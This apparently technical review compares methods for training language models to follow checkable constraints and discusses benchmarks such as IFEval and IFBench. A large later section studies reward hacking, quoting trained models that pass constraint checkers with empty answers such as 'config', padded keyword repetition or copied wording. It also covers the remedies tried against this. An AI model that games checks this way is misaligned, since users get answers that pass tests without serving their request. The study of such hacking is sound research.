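In the matched comparison with DPO, GRPO scored only 30.6 on IFBench instead of 44.6. That difference of 42 prompts is too large to be sampling error. Pyatkin and colleagues don't explain it, but their description of the data suggests a reason.

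The run used only prompts that at least one of five models had answered fully correctly, so it had fewer and easier prompts than most runs. The model therefore had little practice with combinations of constraints, and probably little with the hardest types, which are most like those in IFBench.

Scoring may explain a smaller part of the difference. The paper labels the matched results "strict", while the 44.6 may be a loose score. For GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, loose scores on IFBench were about 4 to 5 points higher than strict ones. If the same is true here, a gap of about 9 or 10 points would remain.

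The same two runs differed only slightly on IFEval, and strict scoring alone could explain that difference. Easy prompts were apparently enough for a high score on familiar constraints, but not for the full gain on unfamiliar ones. Developers who choose training data by its effect on IFEval could easily miss this.

### New prompts and rewriting tasks

Pyatkin and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on ordinary prompts, on tasks like those in the rewriting version of IFBench, and on a mix of the two.

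| Training data | IFEval constraints, ordinary | IFBench constraints, ordinary | IFEval constraints, rewriting | IFBench constraints, rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 89.1 | 45.9 | 85.2 | 71.7 |
| Rewriting tasks | 81.5 | 34.7 | 90.2 | 68.6 |
| Mix | 86.6 | 54.8 | 89.5 | 72.9 |

Training on rewriting improved rewriting only when the constraints were familiar. On IFBench's constraints, the model trained on ordinary prompts did slightly better at rewriting than the model trained on rewriting. For the Qwen base model, the two kinds of training tied at 50.0. According to the paper's text, training on rewriting mostly improved this score, but the table doesn't show that.

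Training on the mix gave the Instruct model its best IFBench score in both formats. On ordinary prompts, it scored 9 points higher than after training on ordinary prompts alone. Varied formats may therefore help with new constraints in the same way as varied constraint types.

Each of these results appears to come from a single run, and runs can differ a lot. After training on ordinary prompts, the Qwen base model scored 87.8 on IFEval and 53.7 on IFBench in the main results, but 79.9 and 55.8 in this experiment. Unless the settings differed, a gap of a few points between two training methods may mean very little.

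### Models that reason first

Base models ended up with higher IFBench scores than post-trained models from the same families, but their IFEval scores were 1 to 4 points lower. The table shows IFBench scores from Pyatkin and colleagues, with the Tülu 3 DPO model again used as the post-trained Llama 3.1.

| Family | Post-trained, before IF-RLVR | Post-trained, after IF-RLVR | Base model, after IF-RLVR |
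|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.5 | 44.6 | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.3 | 45.9 | 53.7 |
| OLMo 2 | 16.7 | 44.6 | 46.6 |

The base models were prompted to reason, and Pyatkin and colleagues attribute their better results to this. The results by constraint group support that explanation. The Qwen base model beat the trained Tülu 3 model by 34 points on sentence constraints, 19 on words and 15 on counting, but by only 4 on format. Planning should help most with constraints such as making each sentence two words longer than the last, and least with those such as ending each sentence with an emoji.

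But the base models differed in more than reasoning. They also had a higher token limit and no KL penalty, and had not been through SFT or DPO. Any of these could have left them freer to find unusual ways of meeting a constraint.

Olmo 3, a later family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, offers a second comparison. Its Think models reason before answering, and its Instruct models answer directly. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a reinforcement learning stage in which prompts with constraints make up 29% of the total for the Think models and 22% for the Instruct models. The rest are mathematics, coding and general chat. Each of the prompts with constraints has up to five, drawn from IFEval and IFTrain.

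The constraint reward is 1 if the answer meets every constraint and 0 otherwise, so all the answers in a group often get the same reward. The training system discards these groups and samples new prompts until the batch is full. This avoids wasted updates, but generating the discarded answers still takes compute.

| | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning | After longer reinforcement learning |
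|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B Think, IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 | – |
| 7B Think, IFBench | 30.0 | 28.3 | 41.6 | – |
| 32B Think, IFEval | 83.7 | 82.3 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| 32B Think, IFBench | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| 7B Instruct, IFEval | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.8 | – |
| 7B Instruct, IFBench | 27.4 | 29.3 | 32.3 | – |
| 32B Instruct, IFEval | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 | – |
| 32B Instruct, IFBench | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 | – |

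(Other tables in the same report differ from these scores by up to 1.7 points.)

Reinforcement learning raised the IFBench scores of both Think models by about 13 points but raised the Instruct models' scores by only 3, even though the Instruct models trained on more constraint prompts. This fits the explanation that reasoning helps with unfamiliar constraints. However, the two kinds of model also had different SFT and DPO data and may have trained for different lengths of time, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

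DPO lowered both scores for the Think models, unlike in Tülu 3. The preferred answers came from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. These pairs train models to reason better in general and are largely unrelated to constraints.

The longest run produced the largest gain. After releasing Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues continued training the 32B Think model from 750 to 2,300 steps, which took another 21 days on 224 GPUs, according to Ai2. The model's score rose by 20.5 points on IFBench and 4.8 on IFEval. The odds of passing increased by a factor of 2.4 on IFBench and 1.9 on IFEval, so the longer training helped at least as much with unfamiliar constraints as with familiar ones. The scores were still rising when the team ran out of computing time and stopped. The model's AlpacaEval score fell by 5 points over the same period.

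In experiments with the 7B model, training on constraints mixed with other tasks led to a similar IFEval score to training on constraints alone, and a higher AlpacaEval score. Training on constraints alone produced higher rewards during training, but Ettinger and colleagues think the mix may have kept the model from fitting those rewards too closely.

The score of 68.1 is more informative than a similar score from a closed model because the developers published the training data, so outsiders can check that the training constraints came from IFEval and IFTrain. However, a few IFTrain constraints closely match constraints in IFBench.

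### Narrow and varied training

These results partly support the claim that models overfit to IFEval. Training on a narrow set of constraints can produce narrow gains. Tülu 3's synthetic SFT data, for example, raised the IFEval score but not the IFEval-OOD score. With IFTrain added and checkers as the reward, much of the improvement carried over to new constraints. A low IFBench score therefore doesn't mean a model can't follow unfamiliar constraints, since Tülu 3 gained 19 points from about a day of training on other constraints.

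The gap between the two tests also shrinks under varied training. It fell from 56 points to 48 for the 8B Tülu 3 model, and from 48 after DPO to 26 at the end of training for the 32B Olmo 3 Think model. Some of the remaining gap is due to IFBench's harder constraints.

Variety may not explain the whole difference between these cases, because Tülu 3's narrow data was used for SFT and the varied data for reinforcement learning. The Olmo 3 results suggest that the training method matters too. The SFT data for the Think models included about 136,000 prompts with constraints from the varied list, all with answers that had passed the checkers, but after SFT the models scored only 30.0 and 37.0 on IFBench.

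The most direct comparison of narrow and varied data comes from preference training. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses one set of training pairs built from 433 IFEval prompts and another built from 2,000 prompts in the training data released with IFBench, which includes IFTrain's constraint types. Each set has about 12,000 examples.

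Their method changes one constraint at a time. If the original constraint is "at least 400 words", a looser version might be "at least 300 words", an overlapping one "300 to 500 words", and an incompatible one "at most 200 words". A 600-word post meets the original constraint but not the overlapping one, while a 350-word post does the opposite. The pairs contrast such answers, so the model has to learn what each version permits. A language model writes a checker for each constraint, and the checker must classify at least five of six test answers correctly.

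| | IFEval (108 held-out prompts) | IFBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, before | 71.2 | 26.5 | 50.9 |
| Trained on pairs from IFEval | 90.7 | 32.0 | 55.4 |
| Trained on pairs from IFBench's training data | 82.2 | 34.9 | 57.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, before | 80.6 | 22.5 | 51.5 |
| Trained on pairs from IFEval | 88.0 | 36.4 | 55.1 |
| Trained on pairs from IFBench's training data | 88.7 | 34.4 | 57.2 |

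All of these models were trained with DPO. Training on the pairs from IFEval raised IFBench scores by 5.5 points for Qwen and 13.9 for Llama, about as much as training on the more varied data. The two data sets differed on IFBench by 2.9 points one way and 2.0 the other, well within the margin of error. Both also raised scores by 4 to 7 points on FollowBench, which includes constraints that a program can't check.

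So training on IFEval's constraints can also improve performance on other constraints. This may be because the rewritten constraints were more varied than the original 25 types. The contrast between similar instructions may also have made the models more sensitive to a constraint's exact wording. A simpler method, which pairs passing answers with failing ones, raised Qwen's IFEval score by 4.5 points but slightly lowered its IFBench score, to 24.8. The choice of answers to compare may therefore matter as much as the number of constraint types.

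### Adding a judge to the reward

Gains from training with checkers carry over less reliably to requirements that a program can't check. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* reports that after IF-RLVR, models beat their starting versions in only 14 of 45 comparisons on tests that grade answers against a list of criteria. An obvious remedy is to reward models for meeting such requirements too.

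In *VerIF*, code checks "hard" constraints on length, keywords and format, and a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, judges "soft" ones such as style. Each check gives a score of 1 if the answer meets every constraint of its type, and the reward is the average of the two scores.

The 22,000 training prompts have an average of 6.2 constraints each. A language model wrote the constraints by reading existing answers and listing requirements they already met, such as a formal tone. Impossible combinations are therefore rare, because at least one answer fits. Scripts added the length limits, because language models are poor at judging length.

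The researchers trained the 8B Tülu 3 SFT model with the full reward and with parts of it removed. Besides IFEval, the table includes CFBench, a test with a broad range of constraint types, and the third turn of Multi-IF.

| Reward | IFEval, strict | Multi-IF, third turn | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63 |
| Code for hard constraints, judge for soft ones | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72 |
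| Judge for all constraints | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70 |
| Judge for soft constraints only | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73 |
| Code for hard constraints only | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59 |

In this experiment, training on soft constraints carried over to hard ones better than the reverse. Training with only code checks improved the model's IFEval score but left its CFBench score lower than before training. Training with only the judge, on soft constraints, raised its score by 10 points on CFBench and 8 on IFEval.

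The comparison puts code at a disadvantage because about 78% of the constraints in the training data are soft. Training with code alone therefore left most of the constraints in each prompt unchecked, and may have taught the model to ignore them. A fairer test would use equal numbers of hard and soft constraints. The paper concludes that removing either part of the reward makes the results worse. This is true on IFEval and Multi-IF, but the version without code had the best CFBench score.

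The full reward also improved performance in other formats. All the training prompts were single-turn and in English, but scores rose at every turn of Multi-IF's multilingual conversations. On SysBench, which tests whether models obey standing instructions from a developer, the score rose from 33.2 to 54.7. AlpacaEval rose from 7.9 to 22.0, though the SFT model had a lot of room to improve. A second model, a 7B reasoning model from DeepSeek, gained about 16 points on IFEval but only 2 on CFBench, and its AlpacaEval score fell slightly.

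The choice of judge made a large difference in *VerIF*. Replacing QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-72B, a larger model that doesn't reason first, lowered the IFEval score from 84.5 to 76.9. In *Soft-SVeRL*, by contrast, a grader six times as large added less than a point. One possible reason for the difference is that the judge in *VerIF* has to decide in a single pass whether an answer meets all the soft constraints, which is hard without working through them.

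A reasoning judge is also slow. Scoring a batch of 512 answers took about 180 seconds on eight GPUs, or roughly 80% of each training step. The researchers trained a smaller 7B judge on about 130,000 of QwQ's verdicts. It took 120 seconds on one GPU, which is still far more computation than a word count needs. A model trained with it scored 80.0 on IFEval and 70 on CFBench.

### Rubrics written by experts

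Some developers write the criteria by hand. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) used rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer to a particular prompt. The researchers work at Surge AI, which sells human-written training data, so they have a commercial interest in the result.

Experts wrote 1,000 training prompts on practical tasks, mostly business writing and scheduling, with 10 to 40 criteria each. Some criteria are explicit in the prompt and others follow from what the user evidently wants. Before using a criterion, its author compared the judge's verdict on a sample answer with their own, then edited the answer to change the correct verdict and checked that the judge's verdict changed too. Rubrics need debugging, much as checkers do. For example, one criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge marked the phrase "his heart"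 as a violation until the author defined alliteration more precisely.

Mehta and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on about 900 of the prompts. GPT-5-mini judged the responses, and the reward was the share of criteria met. On the remaining prompts, that share rose from 57.9% to 73.4%. A Qwen model about 60 times as large scored 73.9% without this training.

The measure gives partial credit, so 73.4% doesn't mean the model completed most tasks. The median task in the data set has 19 criteria. If a model met each one independently 73.4% of the time, it would meet all 19 in only 0.3% of its answers. The test prompts also came from the same group of experts as the training prompts, so the test mainly measures progress on new tasks of a familiar kind.

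The results on tests from other developers are better evidence of transfer. Scores rose from 28.2% to 36.6% on AdvancedIF, which also uses expert rubrics, and from 41.1% to 51.2% on MultiChallenge, a test of long conversations. The largest gain was in remembering instructions from earlier in a conversation, from 23.6% to 45.7%, although every training prompt was single-turn. Mehta and colleagues suggest that keeping track of 20 requirements in one prompt takes the same skill as tracking requirements that build up over several turns. They haven't tested this explanation directly, and all the results come from one training run.

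A small number of carefully written prompts can therefore produce gains that carry over to other tests. The study doesn't establish that expert rubrics work better than checkers, because it includes no run with program-checked constraints on the same model and reports no IFEval or IFBench scores. It also doesn't separate the effect of the experts' criteria from the effect of dense, difficult prompts, which seem to help with program-checked constraints too.

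## Answers that pass the checks but serve the request poorly

Because a checker tests only the constraint, an answer can pass without responding to the request. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, a study from October 2026, gives an example from a frontier model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. Given a request from IFBench without the constraint, the model wrote a full explanation, which three LLM judges rated 9.33 out of 10 on average. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model wrote only "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". This answer passes the check, but the judges gave it 2.00.

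The model was evidently able to answer, and an explanation with five numbers in it would have received the same passing score from IFBench.

### The same requests with and without constraints

The researchers scored frontier models on IFBench for constraint satisfaction and response quality. They measured constraint satisfaction by the usual prompt-level loose accuracy. For response quality, they averaged ratings from GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which each rated from 1 to 10 how well an answer served the request.

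Models that satisfied more constraints tended to give lower-quality responses. To check whether those models were simply worse at answering questions, the researchers also gave the models the same requests without constraints. All the models they compared scored well. Adding the constraints lowered quality, with the largest drops among the models that satisfied the most constraints.

Models can therefore get a high IFBench score partly by prioritizing the constraint over the request. This may help explain why Claude Opus 4.7 scored so far below Gemini 3.1 Pro on IFBench in Ai2's May comparison.

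Pyatkin and colleagues had already seen signs of this in 2025. Among four existing models, the correlation between constraint satisfaction and judged quality was highest for Tülu 3 70B and most negative for Qwen2.5-72B.

### Before and after training on the checks

Comparing versions of one model is more informative about what causes the drop in quality than comparing frontier models, whose training differs in too many ways to isolate the cause. The October study compared three pairs of Olmo 3 models, each pair being the same model after DPO and then after reinforcement learning. In all three pairs, the later model satisfied more constraints but had lower response quality.

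The scores Ettinger and colleagues published for Olmo 3's 32B Instruct model show a similar tradeoff. During reinforcement learning, its IFBench score rose by 3.4 points, while its AlpacaEval score fell from 69.7 to 59.8. Constraints made up only part of that training, so they may not be the only cause.

The October study also ran IF-RLVR on five set-ups: Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without reasoning, and the 8B Tülu 3 model after DPO. Average constraint satisfaction on IFBench rose from 26.98 to 44.93, but response quality fell in every set-up, from an average of 4.51 to 2.96.

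The earlier IF-RLVR run by Pyatkin and colleagues had the same side effect. They removed the constraints from IFEval and IFBench prompts and had GPT-4.1 rate how well each answer served the remaining request. On both benchmarks, GPT-4.1 gave the model higher ratings before IF-RLVR than after it. The table shows how the training changed the model's other scores.

| Tülu 3 8B | After DPO | After IF-RLVR |
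|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.5 | 21.3 |
| GSM8K | 84.3 | 83.2 |
| MMLU | 68.7 | 66.4 |
| BBH (hard reasoning tasks) | 68.7 | 68.9 |

The drop on AlpacaEval is the most worrying change because the prompts there are ordinary user requests, with no constraints added for a checker. IF-RLVR wiped out more than half of the 21.1 points that DPO had added. The score should have held if the model answered poorly only when a constraint got in the way, so the training apparently made its answers worse in general. The damage seems to be mostly to open-ended writing, since scores on arithmetic and reasoning hardly changed.

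### How models satisfy constraints without answering

Many constraints are easier to meet in a short answer. Suppose every word must have a prime number of letters, and each word independently has a 90% chance of complying. A 100-word answer then passes 0.003% of the time, a ten-word answer 35%, and a one-word answer 90%. The checker rewards all passing answers equally, so training favours short ones.

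The results in the October study fit this explanation. After IF-RLVR, the average answer from Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning shrank from 485 tokens to 152. Across the five set-ups, constraints on word choice had the largest gains in satisfaction and the largest losses in quality, along with much shorter answers. In the run by Pyatkin and colleagues, the 8B Tülu 3 model's 41-point gain on IFBench's "words" group may therefore be partly due to answers with little content.

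For one prompt in the study, Qwen3-1.7B had to explain what a piece of Python code does without repeating any word more than five times. Its original answer explained the code in three sentences, passed the check and got a 7 for quality. After IF-RLVR, its whole answer was "config", which also passed but got a 1. For another prompt, the model had to define preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads in a list with an unusual separator. The original model defined all four but didn't use the separator. After training, it used the separator correctly but listed the four words without defining them.

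If a constraint requires a long answer, a model can fill the space with repetition. Pyatkin and colleagues show how an over-optimized model responded to a word problem about the best price for potted flowers. The prompt also asked for at least 972 words, several unrelated keywords and six highlighted sections. The model kept repeating the keywords in bold and never mentioned the price.

Models can also copy the wording of the constraint. *IFDecorator* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) includes examples collected while training a 7B Qwen model to follow constraints. One prompt asked the model to say whether a review of a closed restaurant was positive or negative, using capital letters and putting at least two phrases in italics. The model replied "IT IS ITALIC TEXT OF TEXT IS SO TEXT OF THE DAY", with three phrases in italics.

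### Whether the constraints leave room for a good answer

Defenders of rule checks could reply that the constraints are at fault. IFBench includes some strange ones, and a summary in which each word starts with the next letter of the alphabet will never be very good. Doing what the user asked may then unavoidably lower the quality score.

In a few cases, a reply that doesn't answer the request is clearly right. Pyatkin and colleagues checked their prompts by hand to avoid ones where a model couldn't satisfy both the request and the constraint. Yet three of the 58 constraint types require the model to copy text instead of answering, and one of these includes the words "ignore all other requests". A reply that follows these constraints deserves full marks, but a judge who sees only the original request should give it a 1.

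Such cases are too rare to explain most of the drop. If all 58 types were equally common, these three would make up about 5% of the prompts. Even if a model's quality score fell from 9 to 1 on all of them, its average would fall by only 0.4 points. In the five IF-RLVR set-ups, the average fell by 1.55 points.

The best evidence against the reply comes from prompts where the model passed the check both before and after IF-RLVR. Response quality on these prompts still fell by 1.26 points on average. The constraint allowed a better answer, since the model had already written one. On prompts the model passed only after training, quality fell by 2.05 points, and some of that loss may have been unavoidable.

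The quality scores in the training runs are the opinion of a single judge, GPT-5.6 Sol. Judges tend to prefer longer answers, so the scores may have fallen partly because the answers became much shorter. But the trained Tülu 3 model also lost 12 points on AlpacaEval, which corrects for length. The most extreme answers are also poor by anyone's reading, since "config" doesn't explain a piece of code.

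The judging prompt, which the October study took from Pyatkin and colleagues, asks how well the answer "conforms to the constraints", but the judge sees only the request, with the constraint hidden. A judge may therefore mark down an answer for odd features that the constraint required, such as a French word in every tenth position. This probably exaggerates how much adding constraints lowers the quality of answers. It matters less for prompts that the model passed both before and after training, because both answers had to meet the same constraint.

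### Adding a reward model or other tasks

The obvious remedy is to reward good answers as well as obedient ones. Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward model trained on preferences, which scores how well an answer serves the prompt. If *V* is the reward from the checkers and *S* is the reward model's score, the final reward is

- *V* + 1 if *V* > 0 and *S* > 7
- *V* − 0.5 if *V* > 0 and *S* ≤ 7
- *V* if *V* ≤ 0

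The threshold of 7 is roughly the reward model's average score. With one constraint, a good answer that passes gets 2, a poor one that passes gets 0.5, and any answer that fails gets 0.

| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| After IF-RLVR | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| After IF-RLVR with the reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The bonus prevented most of the loss on AlpacaEval, but the model kept less than half of the gain on IFEval and about a quarter of the gain on IFBench. The remaining gain of 4.5 points on IFBench is close to the smallest that 300 prompts can detect. The comparison may be a little unfair to the combined reward, because that run used eight answers per prompt instead of 16 and stopped after 1,100 steps.

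When a prompt has several constraints, the formula can still favour an empty answer. If *V* is the number of constraints met, a good answer that meets one of three scores 2, while an empty answer that meets all three scores 2.5. A larger bonus would change this, but the score would then depend more on the reward model than on the checkers, and the reward model can be gamed too.

Ettinger and colleagues trained on a mix of tasks instead, and they say AlpacaEval scores stayed high because an LLM judge scored the general chat answers. Mixing tasks keeps each reward simple, because no formula has to weigh the request against a constraint. But the 32B Instruct model still dropped 10 points on AlpacaEval, so mixing tasks doesn't always prevent the damage.

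### Requiring the answer to serve the request

*IFDecorator* uses a separate test, called IntentCheck, to check whether an answer does what the user wanted. A judge model, Qwen2.5-32B, looks for missing parts, gaps in logic and safety problems, then answers yes or no. The reward is 1 if the answer passes IntentCheck and all the other checks, and 0 otherwise, so an empty answer can't make up for failing IntentCheck by meeting more constraints.

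To measure gaming, Guo and colleagues wrote "trip wires", prompts designed to elicit known shortcuts, such as answering with the word "title" in double angle brackets instead of an actual title. A program searches the answers for shortcuts, and the hack rate is the share of trip wires on which it finds at least one. The results don't affect the reward, so the model isn't trained to evade the search.

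IntentCheck cut the hack rate from 14.53% to 7.60%. In a run rewarded only by program checks, the rate peaked at 65.74%. Without IntentCheck, the hack rate was high even with a KL penalty.

A version of the method without IntentCheck scored 90.0 on IFEval, higher than the full method with either a 7B model (83.7) or a 32B model (87.4). Someone choosing between the training methods by IFEval score would have picked the one that led to more gaming of the checks.

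The full method raised the 7B model's IFEval score by 11 points, and its average over 12 general benchmarks stayed about the same. But the judge needed eight GPUs in addition to the eight used for training. A 7B judge took less compute and still reduced gaming, but the average on the general benchmarks fell by 2.3 points.

An all-or-nothing reward also wastes many hard prompts. Guo and colleagues avoided this by choosing prompts that a 32B model passed one to four times in eight attempts. Further filtering left 3,625 training prompts. When they also kept the prompts that the 32B model never passed, the 7B model's IFEval score fell to 79.1.

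Some of the evidence that answers improved isn't independent of the training. The 7B model's score on WildBench, where a model grades the answers, rose from 18.3 to 30.7, but the grader was the same 32B model that had supervised the training, so the gain may partly reflect the kind of answers that grader favors.

### CALIF and its likelihood band

The October study proposes a remedy that doesn't need a judge or a reward model. Its starting point is Bayes' rule. For a request *x*, a constraint *c* and an answer *y*,

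log *p*(*y* | *x*, *c*) = log *p*(*c* | *y*, *x*) + log *p*(*y* | *x*) − log *p*(*c* | *x*).

The last term is the same for every answer. The first term on the right is the chance that the answer meets the constraint, which the checker measures. The second is the chance of this answer given the request alone, which IF-RLVR leaves out. A one-word answer such as "config" is a very unlikely reply to a request for an explanation, so the second term should count against it.

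CALIF, short for Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following, measures this second term with the frozen copy of the starting model that GRPO already uses for its KL penalty. It takes the average log-probability per token, ℓ, of an answer given the request alone. Before training, the starting model writes two reference answers for each prompt. One responds to the request with its constraints and has the value ℓ₀. The other responds to the request alone and has the value ℓ₁, which is normally higher. The reward depends on where a new answer falls:

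- Below ℓ₀, it gets the ordinary checker reward.
- From ℓ₀ to ℓ₁, it also gets a bonus α if it meets at least one constraint.
- Above ℓ₁, it gets nothing.

Suppose ℓ₀ is −1.5 and ℓ₁ is −0.9. With α = 0.1, the value in the main experiments, a passing answer gets 1 at −5, 1.1 at −1.2, and 0 at −0.5.

A bonus of 0.1 can matter because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group. If all eight answers to a prompt pass and four fall inside the band, the rewards are 1.1 and 1.0, and the advantages are +1 and −1. This gap is as large as the one between a pass and a failure in an evenly split group. The rescaling may explain why values of α from 0.001 to 1 all preserved response quality.

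The upper limit is needed because a model can also game likelihood. The table shows how changing the reward affected Qwen3-1.7B when the model did not use reasoning.

| Reward | IFBench | Response quality | ℓ | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 22.2 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Checkers only (IF-RLVR) | 41.4 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Bonus that grows with likelihood | 36.8 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
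| CALIF without the lower limit | 43.0 | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper limit | 30.7 | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.8 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

When the bonus simply grew with likelihood, the model wrote long, repetitive answers, because a phrase becomes easy to predict once it has appeared a few times. Removing the lower limit produced very short answers instead.

The researchers also tried to protect quality with the KL penalty alone. At β = 0.05, quality stayed at 3.98, but the IFBench score rose only to 23.0. This supports the earlier finding from Tülu 3 that a high penalty limits useful changes as well as harmful ones.

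### What CALIF gains and gives up

Averaged over the five set-ups, CALIF preserved quality but gained less than half as much on IFBench as IF-RLVR.

| | IFBench | Response quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.98 | 4.51 |
| After IF-RLVR | 44.93 | 2.96 |
| After CALIF | 34.64 | 4.59 |

In direct comparisons, the judge preferred CALIF's answers to those from IF-RLVR 78.1% of the time, with ties counted as half.

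Tülu 3 8B scored 29.8 on IFBench with CALIF, almost the same as the 30 that Pyatkin and colleagues got with a reward model. The two studies used different settings, but both remedies left the model far below the 44.6 it scored with IF-RLVR alone. So much of the gain from IF-RLVR on unfamiliar constraints may have depended on neglecting the request.

The remedies may also be too cautious. A good recipe in which every word has a prime number of letters would be a very unlikely reply to a plain request for a recipe. If the starting model ignores the constraint when it writes its reference answer, ℓ₀ will be fairly high, and the good recipe will fall below the band and earn no bonus. So CALIF may discourage some real successes on the hardest constraints.

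The researchers also tested the models on three benchmarks that grade answers against lists of criteria, including *AdvancedIF* by He, Li and colleagues (2025). Across five set-ups with nine scores each, CALIF beat the starting model in 40 of 45 comparisons and beat IF-RLVR in 41. IF-RLVR beat the starting model in only 14.

The 45 comparisons aren't independent, because several scores come from the same answers, so the pattern across them is more informative than the count. Nine of IF-RLVR's 14 wins came from the two set-ups with reasoning, so reasoning seems to reduce the harm. IF-RLVR lowered the score for usefulness and factual accuracy in all five set-ups, by 6.3 points on average, but raised the score for format in four. CALIF prevented the drop in usefulness but didn't make the answers noticeably more useful. It changed the usefulness score by less than a point in each set-up, raising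 it in two and lowering it in three.

This is to be expected from the method. Likelihood measures how closely an answer resembles what the starting model would have written, including its mistakes, so a plausible false statement can score as well as a true one.

CALIF compares well with using a judge in training. When the researchers replaced its likelihood bonus with one for answers that a 30-billion-parameter judge rated above average, Tülu 3 8B had slightly higher response quality (5.43 against 5.23 with CALIF) but a lower IFBench score (26.9 against 29.8). CALIF also takes less computation, since it needs at most one extra pass through the frozen model for each answer.

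### Putting a quality score beside the pass rate

Benchmarks could expose empty answers by reporting response quality next to constraint satisfaction. Measuring quality would require a judge, which Zhou and colleagues designed IFEval to avoid, and would bring back problems such as scores that depend on the choice of judge. *IF-RewardBench* (2026), which introduces a set of 842 instructions for testing judges on instruction following, argues that tests of judges often have unreliable labels because the labels came from models or scripts and nobody checked them by hand.

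But the judge would have an easier job than in a benchmark that relies on it completely. Judges are least consistent when assessing precise instructions, and a program would still check those, leaving the judge to assess only whether the answer serves the request. The gap between 9.33 and 2.00 is also far too big to come from the small variations between a judge's runs. Smaller differences, such as CALIF's rise from 4.51 to 4.59, deserve less trust.

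Keeping the two scores separate would preserve the main advantage of rule checks, which is that anyone can reproduce the pass rate exactly, even if they disagree with the judge. Averaging the scores would lose this advantage, and a model could still make up for empty answers by passing more checks. A better single number would be the share of answers that pass the check and reach a minimum quality score, though someone would have to choose the minimum.

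Judging answers costs little in testing. Having three judges rate one answer to each of IFBench's 300 prompts takes 900 judgments, which cost less than $5 in total at the April 2026 prices and rough token count used earlier. Judging costs much more in training, where *IFDecorator* used eight extra GPUs.

Programs can detect some empty answers without a judge. They can search for copied placeholders and flag a sharp fall in average length, which is easy to compute. Neither check is enough alone, because a search for placeholders would miss "config" and a short answer is sometimes the best one.

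Once benchmarks report a quality score, developers could also start training for it, and models would then learn whatever raises the judge's score, even if it doesn't improve the answer. Using a different judge for testing than for training would help somewhat, although judges from different companies give high scores to similar kinds of answers.

Artificial Analysis already accepts these problems in other tests. It still scores IFBench by rules alone, but language models help grade at least four of the nine tests in the November 2026 version of its Intelligence Index. For its test of long office projects, it divides the grading among judges from three companies and assigns each rubric check to the same judge every time. The same arrangement would work for IFBench, and the judges would need to rate only the answers that passed the checker.
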